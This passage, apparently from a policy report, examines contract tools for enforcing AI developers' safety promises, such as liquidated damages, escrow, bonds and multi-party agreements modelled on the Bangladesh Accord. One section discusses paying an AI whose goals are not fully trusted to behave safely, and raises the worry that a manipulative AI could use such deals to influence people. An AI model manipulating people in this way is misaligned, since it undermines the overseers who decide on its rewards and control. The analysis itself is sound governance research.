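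O'Keefe and colleagues also doubted that selling would serve a developer's long-term interests. They may be right about a company that plans decades ahead, but shareholders who want their money sooner could disagree. The clause would be much easier to enforce once the profits appeared in the accounts.

The sample promise avoids the hardest of these problems because dates determine whether it was breached and setting its damages requires no forecast. But it shares one weakness, which is that its wording binds only the Developer, so the Developer could license the model to another company and let that company release it. The contract should treat a release by any affiliate, buyer or licensee as a release by the Developer.

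### What AI developers have agreed to so far

No developer is publicly known to have agreed to liquidated damages for breaking a safety commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the published frameworks as voluntary company policies, and the public commitments covered in earlier sections set no sum for a breach. Private contracts might set one, but most are confidential.

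AI companies accept fixed financial consequences in ordinary business, for example through the delivery terms and minimum payments in the compute contracts described earlier. An enforcer would mainly have to persuade a developer to accept similar terms for its safety commitments.

### When a fine becomes a price

Setting damages too low can be worse than setting none. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait when they were late. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for arriving at least ten minutes late. The other four introduced no fine.

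Late pickups roughly doubled at the centres with the fine, from an average of 8 a week before it to about 16 while it was in force. The average did not fall when they dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, and it was about 19 over the last four weeks. The other centres showed no noticeable change.

Gneezy and Rustichini attribute this to the contract, which had never specified what would happen to late parents. Some may have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. The fine showed them that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, less than a babysitter charged for an hour. Removing the fine didn't restore the uncertainty. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up with ten centres, found the same pattern, with lateness rising most among families that had already been late most often.

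Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge that a very large fine would probably have worked. In a French city that later fined late parents, lateness seems to have fallen, rather than risen as it did in their study. The city had first consulted parents and explained the burden on staff. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a child as a last resort.

Companies calculate more than parents do, so guilt may matter less to them, but they too would probably learn from a fixed penalty how serious the consequences of a breach are. A developer that now worries vaguely about scandal, lawsuits and new laws might be relieved to learn that an early release costs exactly $1 million. A safety contract should therefore charge more for longer breaches and state that the enforcer can still cancel insurance cover, suspend service or ask for a court order after the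 developer pays. Replacing the ban with a daily price may be safer in court, but the best argument against it is that the developer's staff would see releasing an untested model as a service they can buy.

### Stipulated penalties in health care

American health regulators have used fixed penalties for years. When a hospital or clinic faces allegations of fraud, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services can often bar it from Medicare and other federal programmes. Many providers instead sign a corporate integrity agreement, which typically runs for three or five years and requires measures such as staff training and outside audits. Each agreement lists stipulated penalties for breaking its terms.

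GAO's *Office of Inspector General's Use of Agreements* (2018) lists the penalties, which the companies cannot negotiate. A late annual report costs a larger company $2,500 a day, and a false certification costs $50,000. The inspector general raised the penalty for false certification from $5,000 around 2012 to show how seriously it took false statements.

The office rarely demands penalties. It made 652 agreements between July 2005 and July 2017 and sent 41 letters demanding penalties under them. The median demand was $18,000, and the office collected about $5.4 million in total. It also barred four companies or practices from federal programmes for breaking their agreements. The small number of letters could mean that the penalties deterred most breaches or that the office overlooked many. Officials told GAO that they usually ask for more information before they demand a penalty, so some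 leniency is likely.

Even the largest of these penalties, about $3.1 million, would be trivial for a frontier developer. To the extent that they work, it is probably because a clinic also risks losing its Medicare patients, and one that treats mostly those patients may not survive that. The agreements also mostly cover deadlines, training and reports, where the office can prove a breach from documents. An AI contract could use modest daily sums for similar breaches, such as $100,000 for each day that access logs are late, and keep the large sum for an early release.

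The contract should state how to count breaches, as one dispute shows. The HHS inspector general demanded $1,322,500 from Friendship Home Health and its owners for not repaying money that auditors had found they owed. The company and its owners argued that the penalty was $2,500 a day in total, but the judge ruled that it was $2,500 a day for each unpaid obligation, according to HHS. SB 53 also leaves open how to count violations.

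The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement Enforcement* records that the office demanded payment in November 2018 and won the final appeal in June 2020. The owners still did not pay, and the office barred them from federal programmes in January 2021. Another company, Imagimed, owed only $24,000 for a late report, but it filed for bankruptcy and never paid.

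## Putting money in escrow or behind a bond

Imagimed, the company that owed $24,000 for a late report, went bankrupt without paying. An enforcer can guard against this by securing the money before any breach. The developer can hand the money to a neutral party, or pay a guarantor or bank to promise payment.

### Three ways to secure the money

In an escrow, the developer deposits money with an agent that both sides choose, often a bank or trust company. The agent follows written instructions and does not judge disputes. It usually pays when both sides sign a release, or when it receives a ruling from whoever the contract names to settle disputes. If the contract names nobody and the two sides make conflicting demands, the agent will usually hold the money or hand it to a court.

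With a surety bond, the developer keeps its money and pays a guarantor a yearly premium. If the developer defaults, the guarantor pays the beneficiary up to a stated limit and then recovers the money from the developer, unlike a liability insurer, which does not normally recover claims from its customers. The guarantor can usually raise the same defences as the developer, so it will investigate the claim and may refuse to pay.

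A standby letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a beneficiary that presents certain documents. American law gives the bank up to seven business days to check the documents against the list in the letter, and the bank does not investigate whether a breach happened. If the documents match, the bank must pay even if the developer objects, unless there is fraud. It then collects from the developer. The developer can sue to recover the money, but the beneficiary holds it in the meantime.

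| | Escrow | Surety bond | Standby letter of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the money before a breach | The agent | The developer | The developer |
| Who can call on it | Whoever the agreement names | The beneficiary | The beneficiary |
| What proof is needed | A joint release or a ruling | A real default, which the guarantor can dispute | Documents that match the list |
| Who loses if the developer goes bankrupt | Usually nobody, if the agreement is well drafted | The guarantor | The bank |

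The documents required by a letter of credit affect how quickly the enforcer can claim and how easily it could make a false claim. For the release on 10 April, the letter could require the Decider's ruling. Alternatively, it could require only the Tester's certificate that its report was not yet out and a copy of the developer's launch announcement, which would let the enforcer claim the same day. If the letter required only the enforcer's signed statement, little besides fraud law would prevent a false claim. For a sum in the hundreds of millions, waiting two weeks for a ruling seems worthwhile.

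Letters of credit also expire, often after a year, although many renew automatically unless the bank gives notice. The contract should let the enforcer draw the full amount into escrow if the bank declines to renew and the developer finds no replacement. A developer and a friendly lender could still withdraw money from escrow by signing a joint release, so the sample promise's independent trustee should have to sign the release too.

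### What certain collection is worth

In the earlier example, the developer gained $320 million from an early release, and the agreed sum had to be about $635 million to deter it. If escrow makes collection certain, the chance that a developer in breach pays rises from 0.504 to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the required sum falls to about $571 million.

Escrow costs the developer money even if it never breaks its promise. If the money would earn 8% a year in the business but earns 4% in escrow, the developer loses 4%, or about $23 million a year. That is a lot to pay for cutting the agreed sum by a tenth, so an enforcer dealing with a rich developer might reasonably prefer to rely on the courts. Escrow is more valuable when the developer may be unable to pay. If the chance of collecting without escrow were only 0.3, the agreed sum would have to be about $1.9 billion, which the company could hardly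 afford and a court would be more likely to reject as a penalty.

Escrow doesn't help detect breaches or settle disputes over whether one occurred. Out of 100 early releases, the enforcer would still miss 20 and lose its case over another 24. With the clear dates and regular checks described earlier, the deposit would be only $355 million. The smaller deposit would save the developer almost $9 million a year in holding costs, which gives it a reason to make its own breaches easier to prove.

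A bond usually costs less than setting aside cash. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) reports that oil and gas producers typically pay 1% to 2.5% of a bond's value each year, but that weak or careless companies may pay more than 10% to 15%. At those rates, a $571 million bond would cost a trusted developer $6 million to $14 million a year, and a distrusted one $57 million or more. The guarantor may also demand collateral. Because guarantors have little experience of broken AI safety promises, their first quotes could be much higher.

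A guarantor might also watch the developer, but mainly to check that the developer can repay it. If a rich developer breaks the promise, the guarantor pays the claim, recovers the money from the developer and loses very little, so it has little reason to care whether the Tester got its 30 days.

### Who should receive the money

If the enforcer keeps the whole deposit, it has a strong incentive to allege breaches that never happened. If a claim costs $2 million to bring and $571 million is at stake, the claim is worth bringing even if the enforcer has only a 1 in 285 chance of persuading the Decider.

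The enforcer still needs some reward, because otherwise it may not bother to claim. The contract could give it 5%, or about $29 million, and make it pay the developer $5 million if it loses. A claim would then be worthwhile only if the enforcer had at least a 21% chance of winning. With the 70% chance assumed for a real breach, it would expect to gain more than $16 million.

The other 95% could go to a charity that neither side controls, perhaps one that works on preventing pandemics. The developer should not choose the charity after the breach, since it might pick one that it already funds or that owns part of the company. OpenAI, for example, would lose less by paying the OpenAI Foundation than by paying an unrelated charity. The Tester should receive none of the money, because its evidence may decide the case.

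A payment that goes mostly to charity looks even less like compensation for the enforcer's loss, so an American court is more likely to call it a penalty. English courts might accept it more readily. Escrow does not solve this problem, because a court that finds the sum to be a penalty can order its return.

### Bonds for Texas oil wells

Some of the best evidence on bonds comes from the oil industry, where many companies could avoid paying for the damage they caused. Oil producers should plug a well with cement when production ends, because an open well can pollute groundwater. Small producers in Texas often went out of business before plugging their wells and left them to the state.

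Texas began requiring bonds in 1991, but producers with clean records could pay $100 a year instead, and most did. A 2001 law extended the requirement to all producers. Each had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and renewal dates depended on when it had first applied, so the rule reached similar companies at different times, in a nearly random order. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this staggered start to measure the rule's effects.

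The requirement pushed about 5% of producers out of the industry, on top of the roughly 10% that would have left that year anyway. Most of those pushed out were small. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left in the year the rule came in, up from about 17% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. The smallest 80% of producers also cut their output by about 5%.

The environmental record improved. According to the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, departing companies abandoned 65% fewer wells for each lease they had operated, and violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. These results mostly compare the years before and after the change, so they are less certain than the ones on departures,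 though a fall of half or more is hard to dismiss.

Part of the improvement occurred because the producers with the worst environmental records left altogether and production moved to larger companies that followed the rules (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). Large drillers' violations barely changed.

That limits how well the Texas results apply to frontier developers, which resemble the largest producers much more than the smallest. OpenAI could pay $571 million, and an enforcer's main difficulty would be making it pay promptly. A bond would probably make more difference at a young developer with borrowed chips and few assets. Texas could also refuse a licence to a producer without a bond, whereas a lender that insists on one may lose the customer to another lender.

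### Bonds that were too small

The Texas rule worked even though its bonds were small. A producer could post $2 per foot of well depth, or about $6,600 for an average well, and some companies with many wells could post less per well. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 today, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that the bonds covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015. A bond can evidently improve behaviour even when it is much smaller than the cost of the damage.

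Taxpayers cover much of the difference. Congress has set aside $4.7 billion to clean up abandoned wells (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026). On federal land, a producer can now cover all its wells in a state with a $500,000 bond, enough to plug 25 cheap wells or two expensive ones.

Coal companies also post bonds to pay for restoring land after mining. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) counted more than 450 bonds and similar guarantees that mine operators forfeited between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the required work in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%. In the rest, officials did not yet know whether it would be enough. Shortfalls arose when operators departed from the approved mining plan or caused unexpected water pollution. The environmental group Appalachian Voices estimated that restoring mines in seven states would cost $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion, compared with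 $3.8 billion in bonds, according to The Rural Blog (2021).

Regulators can ask for more money, but they often ask too late. GAO describes a Utah mine whose operator had posted $445,000. In 2014 the state recalculated the cost and asked for about $195,000 more, but the operator had already stopped mining and filed for bankruptcy, and it never paid.

An AI deposit could become too small much faster. The $571 million figure is based on a model that earns $40 million a week. If the next model earns $80 million a week, the required deposit doubles to $1.14 billion. The contract should therefore require the deposit to be recalculated before each covered release and forbid the release until the developer has topped it up.

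Some states also accepted "self-bonds", under which a financially sound coal company merely promised to pay for the work. These made up $1.2 billion of the $10.2 billion in bonds that regulators held in 2017. After three of the largest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds. An AI developer's unsecured promise to pay damages is much like a self-bond.

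Even a full surety bond may pay slowly. In Virginia, the guarantor of a forfeited mine has no fixed deadline for choosing between restoring the land and paying the state, according to Virginia Conservation Network's *Reclaiming Coal Mines*. An AI contract should give the guarantor a deadline of a few weeks to make its choice.

Companies can also sell whatever the bond covers. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue American wells were especially likely to be transferred to low-revenue companies, and that transferred wells were less likely to be plugged. According to Congress.wiki's *Bond Improvement and Reclamation Assurance Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that reached the House in January 2026 would make regulators recalculate coal bonds before a permit changes hands. Likewise, a developer should not be able to sell or license a Covered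 Model until the buyer has put up an equal deposit.

### Smokers who staked their own money

Texas producers had to post bonds, but nobody can currently force an AI developer to post one. An experiment with smokers gives some idea of how people respond when such a contract is voluntary.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank in the southern Philippines that approached 2,000 smokers and assigned them to groups at random. The bank offered 781 of them a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Account holders then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money of those who passed and gave the rest to charity, so it gained nothing by failing anyone.

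Only 83 of the 781 signed, or 11%. On average they deposited about 550 pesos ($11), roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. The bank tested everyone again after a year, at short notice and with no deposits at stake. People who had been offered the contract, including the large majority who refused it, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. That is a large effect relative to the control group's pass rate of about 9% to 15%.

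Even so, 66% of those who signed failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. They had deposited about 277 pesos on average, while those who passed had deposited about 1,080. Smokers chose how much to deposit, so the experiment cannot show that larger deposits would have made more of them quit. But the result is a reason not to let developers choose their own stakes, because those most likely to break their promises may put up the least.

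The results carry over to AI companies only loosely. Smokers are tempted by a craving, whereas a developer is tempted by revenue and pressure from rivals, and it has lawyers who can contest the test. The finding about who refused to sign is probably more useful than the size of the effect. Smokers who wanted or expected to quit were more likely to sign, and voluntary escrow may similarly attract the developers that need it least. With only a handful of frontier developers, a sign-up rate of 11% could easily mean that none sign up. Convenience also helped, as about 12% of smokers signed when the bank offered to collect deposits every week, compared with 4% when it did not. An enforcer should probably ask for the deposit when the developer already wants something from the enforcer, such as a loan.

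### Proposals for AI companies

The AI Frontiers essay on catastrophe bonds estimates that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million from investors. If monitors detected a specified technical failure, the money could be held in escrow until a court confirmed that the developer was liable. Victims would be more certain to be paid, though not necessarily quickly.

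This would be a weak way to enforce the sample promise. The fund would pay only after a disaster, and an early release might harm nobody. If the fund did pay, the investors would lose the money, not the developer. To address this, the essay proposes charging careless developers more, using an independent index of their safety practices. But a developer that pays around $10 million a year would hardly give up $320 million to get a better rate.

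A developer could also put something other than cash in escrow:

- **Shares.** At Anthropic's offering price of $83, a deposit of $571 million is about 6.9 million shares. New shares cost the company no cash, but their price might fall when a breach became public. To allow for a 30% fall, the deposit would have to be about 9.8 million shares.
- **Revenue.** Customers' payments for a Covered Model could go into escrow until the Tester's report is out. The deposit would then grow with the gain from an early release, and a developer that waited would have no money tied up. But the customers or their payment processor would have to agree to redirect the money.
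- **Model weights.** Software companies sometimes deposit source code that customers receive if the supplier fails. Handing over the weights of a dangerous model as a forfeit would make matters worse, and storing a second copy would give thieves another target.

The public commitments covered in earlier sections put no money or other assets in escrow against a safety promise, though private contracts might.

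### A beneficiary that cannot sue

An AI system that receives a promise is in a weaker position than a member of the public, because it is not a legal person and cannot make a contract or bring a claim.

The *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, which credits its core idea to Gabriel Weil, suggests a way round this. A developer that wants useful work from an AI whose goals it does not fully trust might offer to reward the AI later for behaving safely. The developer would make separate contracts with several people the AI trusts. Each person would publicly recommend that AIs work for the developer, and in return the developer would owe that person the reward once it had verified that the AI had behaved safely and would spend the money acceptably. If the developer refused to pay, the person could sue. Each person would also promise the AI to spend the money as it asked, but no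 court would enforce that promise.

Escrow would make payment more certain, since no one would have to sue a developer that might be bankrupt by then. But the AI may be unable to check that the contract or the deposit exists, because the developer controls much of what the AI sees. Readers of the proposal raised this objection, and a reply conceded that it was a big problem without a clever solution.

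Others questioned whether such deals are wise. One worried that they would give a manipulative AI more ways to influence people. Another wanted no payment until society can reliably catch AIs that do catastrophic things, and suggested letting the trusted people decide when that is. Those people would then control both the money and when it is paid, and the AI would have no legal remedy if they broke their word.

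## Combining enforcers in one agreement

The nearest working model for an agreement that joins several enforcers comes from the clothing industry in Bangladesh. Brands and trade unions signed a binding safety agreement in 2013, and the unions later took two of the brands to arbitration.

### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Donaghey and Reinecke (2017) point out in *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* that auditors had visited two of its factories shortly before. One brand that bought from the building later admitted it had never thought of structural soundness as a risk.

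Labour groups already had a binding agreement ready, but it needed four brands to sign before it took effect. By 2012 only two had, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Keep all workers safe*. After the collapse, 40 brands, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions signed its successor, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). By July 2015, 220 brands had signed, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

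| Part | Term |
|---|---|
| Control | A committee with up to three seats each for unions and companies, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization |
| Inspection | A chief inspector who works for no company, union or factory. The committee may not interfere without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence |
| Publication | Reports reach the parties within two weeks and the public within six |
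| Duty on brands | Make suppliers carry out repairs by fixed dates, agree prices that let them afford it, and stop buying from those that refuse |
| Money | Each brand pays a share of the running costs, up to $500,000 a year |
| Disputes | The committee rules within 21 days. Either side can then go to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country can enforce the award |

Factory owners had no seat on the committee, but the agreement had power over them because a factory that refused repairs could lose every Accord brand as a customer. In one case, a factory forced out nine workers after their union reported overloaded floors. The Accord's staff ordered the owner to take them back with back pay, and after a six-month investigation the owner did.

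### The two arbitrations

The unions filed cases against two brands in July and October 2016. According to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*, the cases depended on whether the brands had made their suppliers meet the repair deadlines and had agreed prices that let the suppliers pay for the repairs. One brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The second settlement came about two months before the hearing and, according to the unions' law firm, Covington (2018), eight days after the unions filed their written reply.

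In the second settlement, the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund that supports the unions' own work, according to IndustriALL. The $2 million comes to at most about $13,000 a factory, while the average factory needed roughly $250,000 of repairs. Other brands may have shared the cost, and many factories had already done some of the work, so the payment may have been more useful than it appears.

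The arbitrators never ruled on whether either brand had broken the agreement, and they kept both brands' names confidential. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018) shows that the three arbitrators were not in place until February 2017 and took until September to decide that they could hear the claims. The sample promise avoids much of this delay by appointing the Decider in advance.

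### The Accord and the Alliance

Gap, Walmart and other mostly North American brands refused to join the Accord and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which eventually had 29 members. Its members were legally bound only to pay their fees, and no union sat on its board. On paper, the Alliance was in some ways more ambitious than the Accord, since it promised to inspect every factory within a year (*Will Dueling Standards Improve Worker Safety in Bangladesh?*, The Regulatory Review, 2013).

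Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu (2018), in *Five Years After Rana Plaza*, compare the results after five years.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Factories under supervision | 1,631 | 666 |
| Safety problems fixed | 85% | 88% |
| Factories that had finished their original repairs | 127 | 330 |
| Factories cut off for failing to repair | 96 | 168 |

A year earlier, 94% of Accord factories had been behind schedule, compared with 35% of Alliance factories, according to NYU Stern's *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017). These figures weaken the case that binding terms made the difference, though the two schemes may have counted differently and the Alliance had fewer factories to supervise. Both schemes threatened factories with the same penalty, the loss of their Western customers, and arbitration put extra pressure only on the brands.

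Donaghey and Reinecke, who conducted 69 interviews, think the Accord also improved its rival, the Alliance. The Alliance had to defend itself against comparisons with the Accord, so it adopted some of the Accord's terms, and the two agreed on common inspection standards. The Alliance was quicker to pay workers who lost wages when factories closed, while the Accord did more to help workers negotiate for themselves. In *Binding Power*, Anner (2018) largely credits the Accord's legal force and the unions' role in running it for the repairs. That is plausible, but nobody assigned factories to the schemes at random, so the size of the effect is unknown.

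Together, the schemes probably saved lives. Accidents that killed at least five people or injured at least ten fell from 17 in 2013 to between two and five a year from 2014 to 2017. But they may also have greatly reduced employment. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that the reaction to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 28% fewer garment workers by 2017 than it would otherwise have had.

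### Where the likeness to AI ends

The clothing brands promised to discipline other companies, and the factories paid for most of the repairs. A frontier developer would have to restrain itself and bear the cost, which could be hundreds of millions of dollars for one delayed release. It would therefore resist terms that a brand paying $500,000 a year could accept.

Inspectors in Bangladesh could also apply a building code, and they agreed on what counted as a fire door or a locked exit. AI has no such code, so the sample promise relies on dates and a crude test.

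Unions representing the people in danger signed the Accord and could bring a case. A dangerous model might harm anyone, and no union represents everyone at risk. The independent trustee in the sample promise is a weaker substitute, because nobody elects the trustee and it has no members to complain if it does nothing.

### The parts of a combined agreement

Suppose a lender makes the developer a five-year loan and includes the sample promise in the loan agreement. The other parties sign the same agreement or contracts that refer to it.

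| Party | Job | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Tests the model, publishes the report and certifies dates | Does not decide whether there was a breach, and gets none of the money |
| Decider | Rules within 14 days and publishes the finding | Cannot change the terms |
| Escrow agent | Holds $355 million and pays when the Decider rules | Makes no judgement of its own |
| Lender | Brings the claim and stops new lending after a finding | Keeps only 5% of the money |
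| Insurer | Reprices or cancels cover after a finding | Cannot keep the Tester's report secret |
| Trustee | Approves amendments, settlements and changes of Tester | Has no financial tie to the developer or lender |

The loan and the insurance policy should both refer to the Decider's finding. Otherwise the lender and the insurer would each have to prove the breach again, and the developer could argue the same point three times.

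The $355 million calculated earlier is for a release eight weeks early, given clear dates, regular checks and money set aside beforehand. That is about $6.3 million a day. The developer could still challenge the charge as a penalty, so the parties might choose English law.

### One breach, day by day

The developer in the running example releases its model on 10 April, four days before the Tester's report.

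| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The Tester confirms that its access works. It already has the model's digital fingerprint. |
| 30 March | The 30 days of access end, and the Tester starts writing its report. |
| 10 April | The developer opens the model to customers. The Tester certifies that its report is not out and sends the certificate to every party at once. The lender asks for a ruling. |
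| 13 April | The developer replies that the launch was only a preview. Previews count as releases. |
| 14 April | The Tester publishes a favourable report, and the daily charge stops after four days. |
| 17 April | The developer hands over its access logs and the released model's fingerprint, which matches. |
| 22 April | The Decider finds a four-day breach and publishes the finding. |
| 24 April | The escrow agent pays out about $25 million, with 5% for the lender and the rest for the named charity. |
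| 27 April | The lender stops new lending until the developer refills the deposit. The insurer gives 30 days' notice that it will cancel the policy unless the developer changes how it approves releases. |

The developer earned about $23 million from the four days, so it is slightly worse off than if it had waited, even before the lender and the insurer react.

The example also shows a gap in the earlier arithmetic. The lender's 5% is only about $1.3 million, less than the assumed $2 million cost of a claim, so a sensible lender would ignore a breach this short. The contract should therefore make the developer pay the lender's costs if the developer loses, and the Tester should be able to ask for a ruling when the lender doesn't.

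### One false alarm

On 1 June the lender notices an unfamiliar model in the developer's price list and asks for a ruling. The next day the Tester takes the model's fingerprint on the developer's servers. The fingerprint matches a model the Tester reported on in April, which the marketing department has since renamed. On 3 June the Tester certifies the match, and the lender withdraws its claim.

No money has moved, because the escrow agent and the insurer cannot act, and the lender cannot stop lending, until the Decider issues its finding. Even if a compute provider had also signed, it could not have suspended service, because suspension requires a certificate that the Tester had no grounds to issue.

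In the earlier design, a lender that lost a claim had to pay the developer $5 million. Here, that rule would discourage lenders from asking honest questions. A lender that withdraws its claim within two days of the Tester's certificate could instead pay only the developer's legal costs.

### Signs that an agreement is failing

| Failure | Sign | Remedy in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| One firm has two roles | The lender, Tester or insurer also owns, supplies or competes with the developer | Every party discloses its ties, and nobody with a stake in the result decides or tests |
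| The developer replaces a critical auditor | A new Tester arrives soon after a bad report | The trustee must consent, and the old Tester publishes a letter |
| The parties weaken a term before it applies | An amendment appears shortly before a test or launch | A 180-day wait, with models in training under the old terms |
| The model comes out through an affiliate or abroad | A partner launches it, or it appears in one country first | Access by any outsider, in any country and through any company, is a release |
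| Rivals stay outside | The developer cites a competitor's launch as a reason for an exception | No exception for what rivals do |
| The enforcer settles quietly | A claim disappears without a published finding | The trustee approves the settlement, and the Decider publishes its terms |

None of these signs proves bad faith, because companies change auditors for ordinary reasons and some amendments fix real mistakes. Two signs together are more worrying, such as a new Tester and a shorter testing period a month before a launch.

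Quiet settlements are hard to prevent because they often suit both sides. Under the Accord, the unions got money for repairs without the risk of losing the case, and the brand kept its name out of the newspapers. Part of the settlement went to a fund for the unions' own work. There is no sign that this influenced them, but a lender that received a similar payment could easily settle for too little.

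A contract with one developer can't solve the problem of rivals outside the agreement. Even in Bangladesh, Ahlquist and Mosley could trace only a minority of American clothing imports from the country to members of either scheme. A contract could be written to take effect only when, say, three of the leading developers have signed similar terms, which would reassure each that it won't be held back alone. But the 2012 agreement in Bangladesh had such a condition, and it was still two signatures short when Rana Plaza collapsed. A safer version would bind the first developer to the testing duty at once and delay the most expensive duties until others join.

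### When rivals sign together

Conditions that depend on rivals also raise antitrust questions. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to produce less. A safety motive may not be enough to make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

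A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the companies from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

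Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, includes a joint pause among the useful kinds of cooperation, but warns that companies could get into trouble under antitrust law for limiting output, dividing up markets or sharing sensitive information. Because even a weak legal threat may deter them, he proposes new legislation or official guidance to protect responsible cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the dispute over an antitrust exemption suggests. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

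The sample promise is safer under antitrust law than a joint pause because it requires a test and lets each developer choose when to start it. Each developer could also sign separately with the lender, and the Tester could keep each developer's launch dates from the others. But separate contracts are not a complete defence. In 2015 a federal appeals court held Apple liable for organising a price agreement among book publishers, partly through its separate contracts with them. A lender that tells each developer what the others have promised could face a similar accusation. A duty that applies only if rivals accept it too best answers the fear of falling behind, but it is also the feature most likely to attract a lawsuit.

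### When a government has other plans

A government can punish a company for insisting on the terms of its contract. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to relax them. In February 2026, Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech. But in September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and it warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection, according to Nolan.

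Anthropic was defending limits on a customer's conduct, so the case does not directly test a promise about its own conduct. But the Pentagon could also demand a Covered Model before the Tester has reported. The sample promise makes an exception for a government order, and a threat to blacklist the company is not an order. If the contract excused the developer whenever officials applied pressure, a friendly official could free it from its promise with a phone call. Without such an excuse, the developer might have to either break its agreement with the lender or refuse the government. A reasonable compromise would excuse the developer only if it shows the Decider a written order, and would allow release only to the agency that issued the order.

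The government can also take a model off the market faster than any private enforcer. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials could use that power to support a safety promise, but they can also use it for trade or political reasons, and no lender can make them use it when a developer skips a test. A private agreement should say that a withdrawal under government order is not itself a default. Otherwise, the lender might demand repayment just when the developer has lost its best products.

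Bangladesh's experience is somewhat reassuring. By 2018, officials and factory owners wanted the foreign inspectors gone, and the head of the owners' association complained that they were "unnecessarily disturbing us". A Bangladeshi council took over the inspections in 2020, but the brands and unions kept renewing their binding agreement, and its international successor had 300 signatories by September 2026.

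### A checklist for announced arrangements

A developer will rarely answer all of these questions in its announcement. If it leaves any of the first five unanswered, the safest assumption is that the company still enforces the promise itself.

1. Can outsiders read the signed text, or only a summary?
2. Could someone who distrusts the company prove a breach from dates and records?
3. Does the auditor's report reach an outsider at the same time as the company?
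4. Who decides whether there was a breach, by when, and did the parties appoint that person before any dispute?
5. Would the company lose more than it gained, and is the money already out of its hands?
6. Does the enforcer come out ahead if it acts?
7. Whose consent does the company need to change the terms, replace the auditor or settle a claim?
8. Do the terms cover affiliates, licensees, other countries and use inside the company?
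9. What happens if a rival refuses to sign or a government orders a release?
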